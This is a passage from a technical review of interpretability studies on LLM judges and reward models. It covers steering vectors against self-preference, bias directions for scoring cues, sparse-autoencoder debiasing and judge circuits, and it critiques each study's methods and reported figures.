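| Ministral-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.323 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.479 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.475 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.523 |

Without the prompt, the activations clearly contain information about authorship that perplexity does not. For Ministral, the human summaries were usually more predictable than its own, perhaps because the model had seen them in training. But a judge is normally given the question or article, and perplexity then identifies the model's own text almost perfectly. The two accounts therefore make nearly the same predictions in ordinary judging, which helps explain why data from it have not settled the dispute.

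The experiment may show only that AI authorship can be decoded, not authorship by this particular model. The alternative was always a human summary, so a classifier that detected AI text in general would have scored just as well. This is a serious possibility because Ackerman and Panickssery had trouble separating one AI model's writing from another's.

Ardoin and colleagues also created signatures deliberately. They added a random vector to a model's activations while it wrote, then had the same model read the finished text without steering, so any trace of the vector had to come from the text. A small neural network could tell from the model's activations during reading which of two vectors had been added, with an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers did not ask the models to judge any of these texts, so it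 is unknown whether such a signature would affect a verdict.

### Steering a judge away from its own answer

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, did intervene on verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 summarised 1,000 news articles, and Llama then chose the better summary of each article. Three models from other families (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) served as gold judges, whose majority vote stood in for the correct verdict. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders, dropped those with a position flip, and sorted the others into three groups:

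- **Unjustified self-preference:** Llama chose its own summary, but the gold judges chose GPT-3.5's.
- **Justified self-preference:** Llama and the gold judges both chose Llama's summary.
- **Agreement on the other summary:** Llama and the gold judges both chose GPT-3.5's summary.

One version of the prompt hid authorship, and the other told Llama which summary was its own. For each version, the researchers made two kinds of steering vector. One was the average activation in comparisons with an unbiased verdict minus the average in comparisons with a biased one. They found the other by optimisation, adjusting a vector $h$ step by step to minimise

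$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_{\text{other}} \mid x; h) - \log\left(1 - P(y_{\text{own}} \mid x; h)\right)$$

where $y_{\text{other}}$ and $y_{\text{own}}$ are the verdicts for GPT-3.5's summary and Llama's, and $x$ is the prompt. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed in each group. Fine-tuning on the gold judges' preferences is included for comparison.

| Method | Authorship | Unjustified | Justified | Agreement |
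|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Activation differences | Revealed | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimisation | Hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimisation | Revealed | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | Hidden in training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The paper's main result is that steering changed up to 97% of unjustified verdicts. A vector that removed a bias would change those verdicts but leave the justified ones and those for GPT-3.5's summary alone. The vectors from activation differences mostly preserved the verdicts for GPT-3.5's summary, but they also changed 87% to 93% of the justified verdicts. One would expect this from a push towards GPT-3.5's summary, regardless of which summary is better. Suppose Llama chose its own summary in 100 pairs and was wrong in 30. With authorship hidden, this kind of vector would correct 29 of the 30 errors but overturn 61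 of the 70 correct verdicts, so errors would rise from 30 to 62.

The way the researchers made the vectors could produce such a push. All the biased verdicts chose Llama's own summary, so if most of the unbiased ones chose GPT-3.5's, the difference between the averages would partly represent the choice itself. When the prompt revealed authorship, it also asked for the answer "Mine" or "Other", so the vector may have encoded little more than a preference for the word "Other". The optimised vectors had a similar problem because the researchers trained them only on cases in which the gold judges preferred GPT-3.5's summary. A vector that always produced that choice would have minimised the loss.

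Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors were unstable on correct verdicts. They suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or a nonlinear representation. That is possible, but a general push towards the other answer explains the results for the activation differences more simply.

The table above omits one baseline, a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference, because its figures are hard to reconcile with the stated metric. The paper describes all its figures as shares of verdicts that changed, and for this baseline it gives 0% for unjustified verdicts, 100% for justified ones and 88% for agreement. It would be very strange if the warning reversed every justified verdict and no unjustified ones. The figures make sense if the last two are shares of verdicts that stayed the same, which is how the paper's methods section defines stability. The row for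 optimisation with authorship revealed may have the same problem, since 78% and 83% would also be more plausible as shares of verdicts that stayed the same. The rows for activation differences fit the stated metric, and the paper's text describes them the same way.

The gold labels are least reliable in the cases that the study classed as unjustified and counted as bias. Human annotators agreed with the gold judges in 84.7% of justified cases and 90.5% of agreement cases, but in only 43.8% of unjustified cases. If the annotators always picked one of the two summaries, they sided with Llama in the other 56% of unjustified cases. If so, reversing nearly all of the unjustified verdicts would have made the judge slightly worse by the annotators' standard.

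Most of the same researchers later worked on Roytburg and colleagues' study. With that study's control, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no self-preference on the same news dataset, and voted for other models' inferior summaries about 20 points more often than for their own. Roytburg and colleagues warn that interventions may be targeting a judge's uncertainty instead of self-preference. They did not repeat the test on this dataset with Llama, so it is still unclear whether the steered judge had much self-preference to remove.

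A better test could build on an experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery. They added their self-recognition vector to the activations at the tokens of one of two texts, and the model changed its decision about which text it had written. If the same edit also changed which text the model judged to be better, recognition could affect preference even when the wording stays the same. The test would need to control for tone, because the vector responds most to cheerful, conversational text, which a judge may prefer regardless of who wrote it.

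## Directions in activations for labels, tone and length when a judge gives scores

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for directions in a judge's activations along which its scores shift. It mostly uses notes about an answer, which a researcher can add without changing the answer's wording. Such notes are easier to study than who seems to have written an answer, because changing the apparent author usually means changing the answer. The judges score one answer at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10.

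### Seven cues in favourable and unfavourable versions

The researchers took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, 4,500 in all, on subjects including mathematics, science and social reasoning. For each question, a model drawn at random from a pool of six wrote an answer. They then made 14 altered copies of every answer, a favourable and an unfavourable one for each of seven cues. Four cues add only a label or a note. The citation cue inserts markers into otherwise unchanged text, and the tone and length cues reword the answer while keeping its content.

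The table shows the average change in the scores given by Llama-3.1-8B, the study's main judge. Its average score for the original answers was 5.84.

| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer opinion | Most reviewers rated it highly | −0.46 | Few reviewers rated it highly | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | Known extremist | −0.94 |
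| Citations | Invented reference | +0.02 | Note that no source supports the claims | −0.79 |
| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
| Revision | Carefully revised | +0.77 | Unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |
| Source model | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Neutral and scholarly | +0.17 | Emotional | −0.07 |

On average, the unfavourable versions lowered scores by 0.70 points and the favourable ones raised them by 0.07. All seven judges in the study showed this asymmetry. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised them by between 0.02 and 0.24 points, excluding peer opinion and identity, whose favourable versions lowered scores.

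Xu and colleagues compare the asymmetry to negativity bias in people. That comparison holds only if the two versions of a cue are equally strong, which is doubtful for an advocate and an extremist. The presence of a note may also affect scores, whatever it says. Averaged over its two versions, the note about peer opinion lowered scores by about a point, much as any origin label shifted the verdicts of the small judges that Tapwal and colleagues tested. A neutral note, such as one stating the date, would separate the effect of a note's presence from that of its content, but the study didn't include one. Presence alone can't explain everything, since the note about careful revision raised scores.

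The effects also vary by benchmark. Unfavourable peer opinion caused a drop of 2.46 points on common-sense questions and 1.03 points on biomedical questions. Attribution to an extremist caused a drop of 2.03 points on BBQ, which tests for social bias, and 0.55 points on school mathematics.

Whether these changes count as bias depends on whether the notes are evidence of quality. To check this, annotators compared answers with and without the notes on a scale where 3 means equal quality. For the four cues tested this way, the average ratings of overall quality were between 2.96 and 2.99. But the annotators saw both versions and could tell that the answers were otherwise identical. A judge that scores one answer at a time can't make that comparison, and a note that earlier reviewers had a low opinion of the answer gives it some reason to doubt the answer. The published prompt templates also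 contain the answer but not the question, although the paper defines the judge's input as both. If the judges didn't see the question, the note was a larger share of the information they had.

### Estimating a bias direction

The researchers examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, and ran most of the analysis on Llama. At every layer, they recorded the residual stream at the last token before the score. For each pair of an original answer $x$ and its altered copy $x'$, they computed the difference

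$$\Delta h_\ell = h_\ell(x') - h_\ell(x)$$

They kept only pairs where the cue moved the score at least two points in the expected direction. From these pairs, they estimated a bias direction using six methods, which fall into two families.

Three estimators summarise the differences by their average, their geometric median (which outliers affect less) or their first principal component (the axis along which they vary most). The other three, linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, fit a boundary between two groups of activations and take the direction at right angles to it. One group comes from the original answers, and the other from those altered answers whose activations lie unusually far from the originals. The researchers scaled every direction to length 1 so that its length would not affect the strength of later edits.

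The two families of methods are prone to different errors. A few activation values that vary widely for unrelated reasons can dominate an average, while a classifier can rely on a tiny difference that separates the training examples but has little to do with the score. A direction that both families find is therefore less likely to be an artefact of either method. At layer 25 of Llama, the cosine between directions was at least 0.91 within a family and between 0.55 and 0.65 across families. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.05, so the overlap across families is far beyond chance, but it is only partial, since a cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees.

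Some of the agreement is built in, however. Xu and colleagues write that the two families share no training signal, but both use the same original answers and overlapping sets of altered ones. Linear discriminant analysis even starts from a difference of averages:

$$v_{\text{LDA}} \propto S_W^{-1}\left(\mu_{\text{altered}} - \mu_{\text{original}}\right)$$

Here each $\mu$ is the average activation of a group, and $S_W$ measures the variation within the groups. The cosine between $v_{\text{LDA}}$ and the difference of averages in the brackets is positive for any data. The agreement across families is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the methods had used separate data.

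Representing each cue by a single direction is also a simplification, because the first principal component accounts for only 39% to 47% of the variation in the differences, depending on the cue. The first five components together account for 83% to 89%.

The choice of pairs is a larger problem. The researchers used only pairs in which the score changed, on the grounds that the others contain no bias to explain. They compare this to a case-control study, which starts with patients who have the disease. But in every pair used for an unfavourable cue, the altered answer scored at least two points lower, so the difference between the activations probably mixes the cue with the lower score. The self-preference vectors discussed earlier had a similar flaw. The paper does not report trying either of two possible remedies. One is to compute a second direction from ordinary answers whose scores differ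 by two points or more, and remove it from the bias direction. The other is to include pairs in which the cue was present but the score stayed the same.

### Steering scores down and up

To test whether the directions affect the score, the researchers added one of them to Llama's activations at a single layer while the judge scored unaltered answers. They used the greatest strength at which at least 93% of outputs were still valid scores and the edit disturbed the ranking of the answers no more than the written cue did.

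The Wasserstein distance measures the effect as the average number of points by which scores must move to turn one distribution into another. If every score falls by two points, the distance is 2. The table compares the effect of each written cue with the effects of the cue's own direction, the other cues' directions, and random directions of the same size.

| Unfavourable cue | Written cue | Own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
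|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer opinion | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Across the six cue directions the researchers tested, pushing activations along a cue's own direction had about 6 to 11 times the effect of pushing them along random directions, so the scoring is not upset by just any push of this size. The "order of magnitude" in the abstract is accurate only for the strongest cue direction. Random directions are also a weak control, because in a space with so many dimensions they are nearly at right angles to whatever direction sets the score.

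Comparing a cue's direction with those borrowed from other cues is a harder test than comparing it with random directions. Borrowed directions moved scores 2.8 to 4.5 times as much as random ones, but less than half as much as the cue's own. The comparison is uneven for citations because the cue's own figure of 1.62 comes from a classifier's direction at layer 30, while the borrowed directions are principal components at layer 31. The citation cue's own principal component reached 0.84 at its best layer, not much more than the 0.71 from borrowed directions.

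Xu and colleagues infer that the cues share part of a low-dimensional subspace and that each cue also has its own part. This control shows that the directions contain more than a shared axis for the score itself, but it does not rule out such an axis, although they say it does. The shared part may still be a shift towards lower scores, and a cue's own direction may work better partly because it contains more of that shift.

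Edits at earlier layers are harder to explain this way. At layer 15 of 32, a classifier's direction for peer opinion shifted scores by 1.74, slightly more than the written note did. At layer 7, the geometric median shifted them by 1.33. The judge has probably not computed a score by these layers, so the directions may carry information that later layers use to produce it.

The researchers also subtracted the directions while the judge scored altered answers. They tested three unfavourable cues and included only cases where the score had fallen by at least two points. Subtraction closed 52% to 62% of the gap between the altered and original score distributions. When they estimated the direction on some of the cases and tested it on others, it closed 45% to 54%. Around half of the gap remained, although the paper describes the scores as near baseline.

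For comparison, a language model rewrote the answers to remove the cue, but this closed only 9% to 15% of the gap. That is surprisingly little because, for peer opinion and revision, deleting the added note would restore the original answer exactly. The rewriting must therefore have missed notes or changed the answers in other ways. The comparison also favours steering, because the researchers applied steering only to answers they already knew were affected. Subtracting the direction from ordinary answers would presumably raise their scores, just as adding it lowers them.

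Xu and colleagues use steering to test the directions, not to remove bias. They claim only that moving activations along a direction is enough to change scores (causal influence), not that the judge relies on that direction when it scores normally (causal use). Their caution is justified because the edits moved scores about twice as far as the written cues did.

Ablating a direction comes closer to testing whether the model uses it, as with the self-recognition vector. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) computed directions from differences between average activations in five reward models, then removed each activation's component along them. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. The same method largely failed to reduce sycophancy (a preference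 for answers that agree with the user) and sensitivity to the writing styles of particular models. A single direction may therefore capture the effect of a simple cue such as length but miss most of the effect of a more complex one. Xu and colleagues always subtracted a fixed amount, so it is unclear how much of each cue's effect would disappear if they removed only the component present in each activation.

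### Predicting lowered scores on new benchmarks

The researchers also used the directions to predict which scores a cue would lower by at least one point. They projected the activations at each layer onto two of the estimated directions and trained a logistic regression on the projections from six of the nine benchmarks. The predictor reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the other three benchmarks, compared with 0.87 on new questions from those six. Five other choices of held-out benchmarks gave AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.83. A more flexible model with many more features did better on familiar benchmarks (0.90) but worse on unseen ones (0.75), so the projections seem to capture something that does not depend on the subject.

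GPT-4o-mini, used as a text-only detector, had an AUROC of about 0.63. It was given the answer and asked whether a judge was likely to give the answer a reduced score. It had no training on the task, whereas the logistic regression had learned from thousands of labelled examples. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer baseline. It might do well, because the new benchmarks used the same cues as the training data. Recognising the cue alone would help a great deal in predicting a reduced score, because unfavourable peer opinion lowers scores by 1.56 points on average and an emotional tone by 0.07. The activations contain enough information to recognise the cue, since a classifier could use them to tell original answers from unfavourably altered ones with an AUROC of 0.97.

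The comparison also lacks a baseline that uses the score itself. The predictor uses activations from just before the judge prints its score, so it saves almost no computation over waiting for the score. A low score is already some evidence that a cue has lowered it, and the comparison does not show how much the activations add to that evidence. The test of the probes for position flips was stronger because its baseline included the judge's choice and logits.

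The study's default prompt tells the judge to be very strict and to print a single number, so there is no written rationale to compare with these measurements. The study also tested prompts that ask for reasoning first. With GPT-4.1, reasoning hardly changed the penalty for unfavourable cues under strict instructions (0.35 points with reasoning, 0.36 without) and slightly increased it under lenient ones (0.86 with, 0.75 without). The researchers did not examine whether the reasoning mentioned the cues. If a judge reasons first, a cue could also affect the score through the written reasoning, and directions estimated without reasoning might no longer apply.

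### Formatting features in reward models

Averaging activations tends to mix a cue with whatever accompanies it. A sparse autoencoder is one way to separate the mixture. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features while using only a few features at a time. In its usual form, an encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation of $h$, and training minimises

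$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \text{Dec}(f) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. People can often recognise what a feature responds to. For example, one feature in Llama-3.1-8B responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, studied six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, using published autoencoders for that base model. The autoencoders represent 4,096 activation values with 131,072 features, of which roughly 34 to 50 are active for a typical input in the first ten layers. The researchers generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one with Markdown and one without, and selected the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. Most of the leading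 candidates were in layers 1 to 3. When a reward model scored an answer, the researchers set these ten features to zero and passed the rebuilt activations on to the next layer.

The six models were tested on RM-Bench, which varies the answers' formatting across three levels. At the easy level the better answer is also better formatted, at the normal level both answers have the same formatting, and at the hard level the worse answer is better formatted. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points at the hard level, fell by 5.1 at the easy level and fell by 1.0 at the normal level. These changes are consistent with a weaker preference for formatting. Much of the preference remained, since the average gap in accuracy between the easy and hard levels shrank only from 42 points to about 30.

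Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, which resembles the simplest estimator in the study of judges. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. One model's accuracy dropped from 88.9% to 20.8% at the easy level and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% at the hard level, so it had apparently begun to prefer plain text. Sun and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. However, Fein and colleagues removed directions based on averages with little loss of accuracy, which suggests otherwise. The subtraction Sun and colleagues used may have been too strong, because they subtracted the whole average difference at several layers, even when an answer had no formatting.

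Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, combined the two approaches. They trained an autoencoder with one designated feature for each of seven attributes, including length, formatting and confidence. Instead of suppressing these features, they edited the reward head, the final set of weights $w$ that turns the last activation into a score:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

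Here $C$ is the direction in which activations vary together with the attribute's feature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the same scores as removing the component along $C$ from the last activation, as Fein and colleagues did with their directions.

Combining several such edits raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3 points on the hard level of RM-Bench, 6.9 on a benchmark of superficial biases and 18.0 on a set of pairs from Chatbot Arena. People had preferred the shorter answer in every Chatbot Arena pair, so a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The gain on that set could therefore reflect a new bias towards short answers as well as the removal of an old bias towards long ones. A training experiment somewhat reduces this concern. A small model wrote answers averaging 285 words when trained with an edited reward model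 and 331 when trained with the original, and another model rated the shorter answers slightly higher.

With a single edit per dataset, the autoencoder's decoder direction for an attribute raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, while $C$ raised it by 6.0 to 15.7 points. The designated features tracked their attributes fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.55 on held-out data, but the decoder's directions for those features had little effect on the reward.

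## Tracing the layers and components that compute a rating

Changing a judge model's activations along a particular direction can shift its score, but this doesn't show which parts of the model produce the score. To find those parts, researchers trace how the difference between two prompts passes through the layers to the rating.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, start from an apparent contradiction in how Gemma-3-12B judged two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, but answered "No" when asked whether the sentences were similar. These answers could be consistent, because 3 is the midpoint of the scale and a judge that says "Yes" only from 4 upwards would give both. However, the dataset's own score for the pair was at least 4, so the "No" was wrong.

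The researchers hypothesized that a judge first forms an assessment that does not depend on the format, and that separate parts of the model then turn it into a number or a word. To test this, they looked for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that account for a particular behaviour.

### Scoring every connection

An edge is a connection from a sender (an attention head or MLP) to a receiver, a later component that takes the sender's output as input. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges for a single task, far too many to patch one at a time. Edge attribution patching instead estimates all their effects at once.

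The method needs pairs of prompts with the same template and the same number of tokens but opposite correct answers, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. One prompt serves as the clean prompt and the other as the corrupted one. The researcher runs both and records the output of every component. The quantity to explain is the expected rating at the last token,

$$\text{EV} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot P(r)$$

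where $P(r)$ is the probability of rating $r$. A judge that gives 3 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each has an expected rating of 3.5. One backward pass through the corrupted run then gives the gradient of this value at every receiver, and the score of the edge from sender $S$ to receiver $R$ is

$$\text{score}(S \to R) = m\,(S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupt}}) \cdot \nabla_R \text{EV}$$

If the sender's output differs by (0.5, −1) between the two runs and the gradient is (0.6, 0.1), their dot product is 0.2, so restoring this edge should raise the expected rating by about 0.2. The factor $m$ is 1 or −1, which keeps pairs where the clean prompt should get the higher rating from cancelling pairs where it should get the lower one.

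*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced scoring every edge and keeping the top $k$. Feldhus and colleagues use a version from *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) that also scores edges between different tokens, which matter when a judge compares two sentences. The score for these edges includes the attention weight between the two tokens.

The scores are estimates that assume the output changes in proportion to the activation. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared such estimates with the effects measured by actually patching individual components. On three tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, the average error for the five most important components was between 20% and 53% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, an attention head with the seventh-largest true effect ranked 27th by the estimate. An edge with a high score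 is therefore a candidate that still has to be confirmed by an intervention.

### How few edges carry the difference

Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits in five open-weight models on five tasks. The models judged a sentence's grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how helpful a RewardBench answer is, and how positive a Yelp review is. To check each circuit, the researchers started from the corrupted run, restored the clean activations along the highest-scoring edges, and measured how much of the gap in expected rating this closed.

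In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the gap, while random edges recovered almost none. For helpfulness in Gemma-3-27B, five edges were enough. The method failed for helpfulness and reviews in Gemma-3-12B, where recovery stayed near zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery rose slowly for entailment and peaked at about 40% for reviews. These figures are medians, so a circuit can score well even if it works poorly for many individual pairs.

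A few edges can carry the difference even if many more are needed to compute the judgment. A restored activation comes from a complete run on the clean prompt, so an edge near the output can carry a result that thousands of earlier edges helped to produce. The five edges in Gemma-3-27B are in deep layers, which fits this reading.

### A shared evaluator and format-specific parts

For each dataset, the researchers traced a second circuit with a question that called for a label, such as "Yes" or "No". They then split the two circuits:

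$$C_{\text{shared}} = C_{\text{rating}} \cap C_{\text{label}}, \qquad C_{\text{rating only}} = C_{\text{rating}} \setminus C_{\text{label}}$$

They call the part shared by both circuits the latent evaluator, and the parts found in only one circuit the task formatters. On the grammar task, they report that 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma-3-12B belonged to the shared part, 9 only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the label circuit.

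The positions of these heads do not fit the hypothesis neatly. If the model evaluates first and formats last, the shared heads should come before the format-specific ones. But the three shared heads are in layers 45 to 47, the last three of the model, while some format-specific heads are as early as layer 6. The researchers say the shared heads mainly pass information from the end of the instruction to the token where the rating appears. They may be passing on a judgment already computed across the earlier layers, where the shared components are mostly MLPs.

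The circuits for different tasks also overlap. In Gemma-3-12B, any two tasks shared at least about half their components. The shared components could be a general mechanism for judging, or they could be what the model needs to answer any question about a text.

### Removing the shared components

To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers set the shared components to zero and tested the models on factual questions. If the components serve judgment in particular, zeroing them should leave factual knowledge intact. The researchers zeroed between 2 and 10 heads and MLPs, depending on the model, and as a control zeroed the same number of random ones outside the shared part. The table shows percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge and on sentences the model had to complete with a fact.

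| Model | Clinical: intact | Shared part removed | Random parts removed | Facts: intact | Shared part removed | Random parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 48 | 20 | 44.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 47 | 22 | 62.7 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79 | 18 | 56 | 60.3 | 49.7 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88 | 85 | 63 | 62.3 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79 | 82 | 80 | 59.3 | 46.3 | 62.3 |

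Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the shared part is a separate module for judging in every model except Gemma-3-12B. In the other four, removing it did less damage than removing random components in 19 of 20 comparisons, which covered clinical knowledge, algebra, physics and two sets of yes-or-no questions. This count overstates the evidence. Without the shared part, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lost almost all of their ability to complete factual sentences, so their shared components do more than judge. In Gemma-3-27B, removing random components did little harm either, so there is hardly any difference to interpret. The random components could also come from any layer, and losing some layers does much more damage than losing others.

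The other half of the argument, that judgment collapses without the shared part, comes from a different intervention, in which the researchers replaced activations along the shared edges with activations from the corrupted prompt. That prompt has the opposite correct answer, so this should pull the rating the wrong way in any case. The choice of intervention can matter a great deal. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing the same neurons' values with those from other inputs. A fair test would apply the same intervention to both judgment and knowledge.

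In Gemma-3-12B, the shared part also supports other abilities. Removing only its three shared attention heads lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 14 to 18 points, while removing three random heads had almost no effect. Performance on the yes-or-no questions and the factual sentences hardly dropped. Perhaps these heads help the model choose among several listed options, which would be useful for both exams and ratings.

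### Moving activations from one format to another

A more direct test of the hypothesis is to move the judgment between formats. The researchers recorded the shared components' activations while a model gave a text a high rating, then inserted them while the same model answered a label question that it would normally answer negatively. If the shared components hold a judgment that both formats use, the answer should change to the positive label. The table shows the percentage of times it did, with an asterisk where there were at most 26 pairs.

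| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0 |
| Entailment | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Reviews | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Helpfulness | 100 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

Qwen2.5-7B answered with "Yes" or "Entailment", never with the number 5, so the activations carried something more general than a rating token. In the other four models, however, most answers changed in only 2 of 19 combinations.

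Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the format-specific parts not accepting the inserted pattern. They point out that the entailment task has three competing labels, so a positive signal may not select one of them. But the transfer also failed on reviews, where the answer is "Yes" or "No", and it worked on entailment in Qwen2.5-7B. They acknowledge that the shared components may instead represent the judgment differently in each format.

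Their steering experiments support that alternative. They averaged the difference between high-rated and low-rated prompts at the shared components, then added the resulting vector while the model rated other texts. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector from grammar ratings raised the average similarity rating from 2.86 to 4.95. A vector from the yes-or-no version of the similarity task lowered it to 2.08, and in the other four models such vectors changed the rating by less than 0.7 points in either direction. The parts of the model that output ratings were the same in both tests, so they cannot easily explain why only the grammar vector raised the rating. The rating and yes-or-no formats more probably use different directions within the same components.

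Transferring activations from a label prompt to a rating prompt rarely changed the printed rating either. In all but two of 24 combinations, it raised a low rating to 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs. This was true even for Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations had transferred well from ratings to labels. There is therefore good evidence of a judgment shared across formats only for that model, and only when moving from ratings to labels.

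The researchers also tried to bypass the output parts by reading a score from a single direction in one attention head. They found the direction without human labels, by training it to reproduce the model's own ratings. On the three datasets with human scores, this score agreed with people better than the expected rating did in only 2 of 15 combinations. The expected rating agreed with people better than the printed rating did in 14 of 15. It requires only the output probabilities, so some of the information lost in a printed score is available without looking inside the model.

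Whichever account of the format effect is right, a written rationale would probably not reveal it, because a rationale gives reasons about the texts and the requested format is not a property of the texts. If Gemma-3-12B had explained its answers about the boy and the lake, it might have mentioned both the common scene and some differences in detail for the 3, and only the differences for the "No". Each explanation could describe the sentences accurately, but neither would mention the format, which is what made the two answers differ. The prompts in this study asked only for a rating or label, so there were no rationales to check.

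### Different methods, different circuits

The split into shared and format-specific parts depends on which edges the method selects, and other methods select different ones. Feldhus and colleagues compared their circuits with those from ACDC, a slower algorithm that tests each edge in a separate run and removes those with little effect. On ten pairs from the entailment dataset, the two methods had only 3% of their combined edges in common for Qwen2.5-7B and 2% for Gemma-3-12B. This is more than chance but far below the 31% and 21% overlap between two gradient-based methods. The overlap with ACDC was larger for whole components, at 16% and 31%.

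In general, more than one circuit can explain the same behavior. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a small network that computes exclusive-or, a simple logical operation, and found that 4 of 56 candidate formulas were valid descriptions of it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits in the language model GPT-2 that each reached 100% accuracy on a task about who receives an object but shared only 4.1% of their combined edges. Edge attribution patching also selected different circuits when the researchers changed only the people's names in the prompts.

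Redundancy also complicates ablation. Chen and colleagues found three edges that together solved the task with 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who tested the edges one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

A difference between two circuits does not prove that the model computes two things differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for copying common and rare tokens. The circuits looked specialised, but edges found only for common tokens also helped with rare ones, and vice versa. Similarly, some of a judge's edges that seem specific to a format may just reflect the choice of examples. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, two circuits that Feldhus and colleagues traced from separate halves of the same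 rating data shared only 35% of their combined top edges, even though the format was identical. One test would be to restore the rating-only edges during a label prompt and see whether they help there too.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. For judges, alternative circuits may therefore be most common in close cases.

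### Planting errors in summaries

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) trace how a single error affects a rating. They studied two models trained specifically to evaluate text, Themis (built on Llama-3-8B) and Prometheus (built on Mistral-7B). Both have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The models rated summaries of news articles on a scale from 1 to 5.

GPT-4o planted one error in each summary and listed the words it had changed. Four kinds of error affect readability: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling and a change of order. The other four affect accuracy: a swapped name, a changed number or date, a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, and an antonym or negation. The researchers drew 200 pairs of correct and corrupted summaries for each kind of error, repeated this with three random seeds, and analysed only pairs in which the rating changed.

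They measured each patch with the normalised patching effect, which is 1 when the patch fully restores the judge's behaviour on the correct summary. They patched activations at the last token of the prompt, where the judge produces its rating, and in a six-token window starting at the error.

The MLPs in layers 0 to 5 had a clear effect at the error for every kind of error. In such early layers, a token's activations still mostly represent the word itself, so restoring them is close to putting the correct word back. The effect therefore doesn't show that the judge has recognised a mistake.

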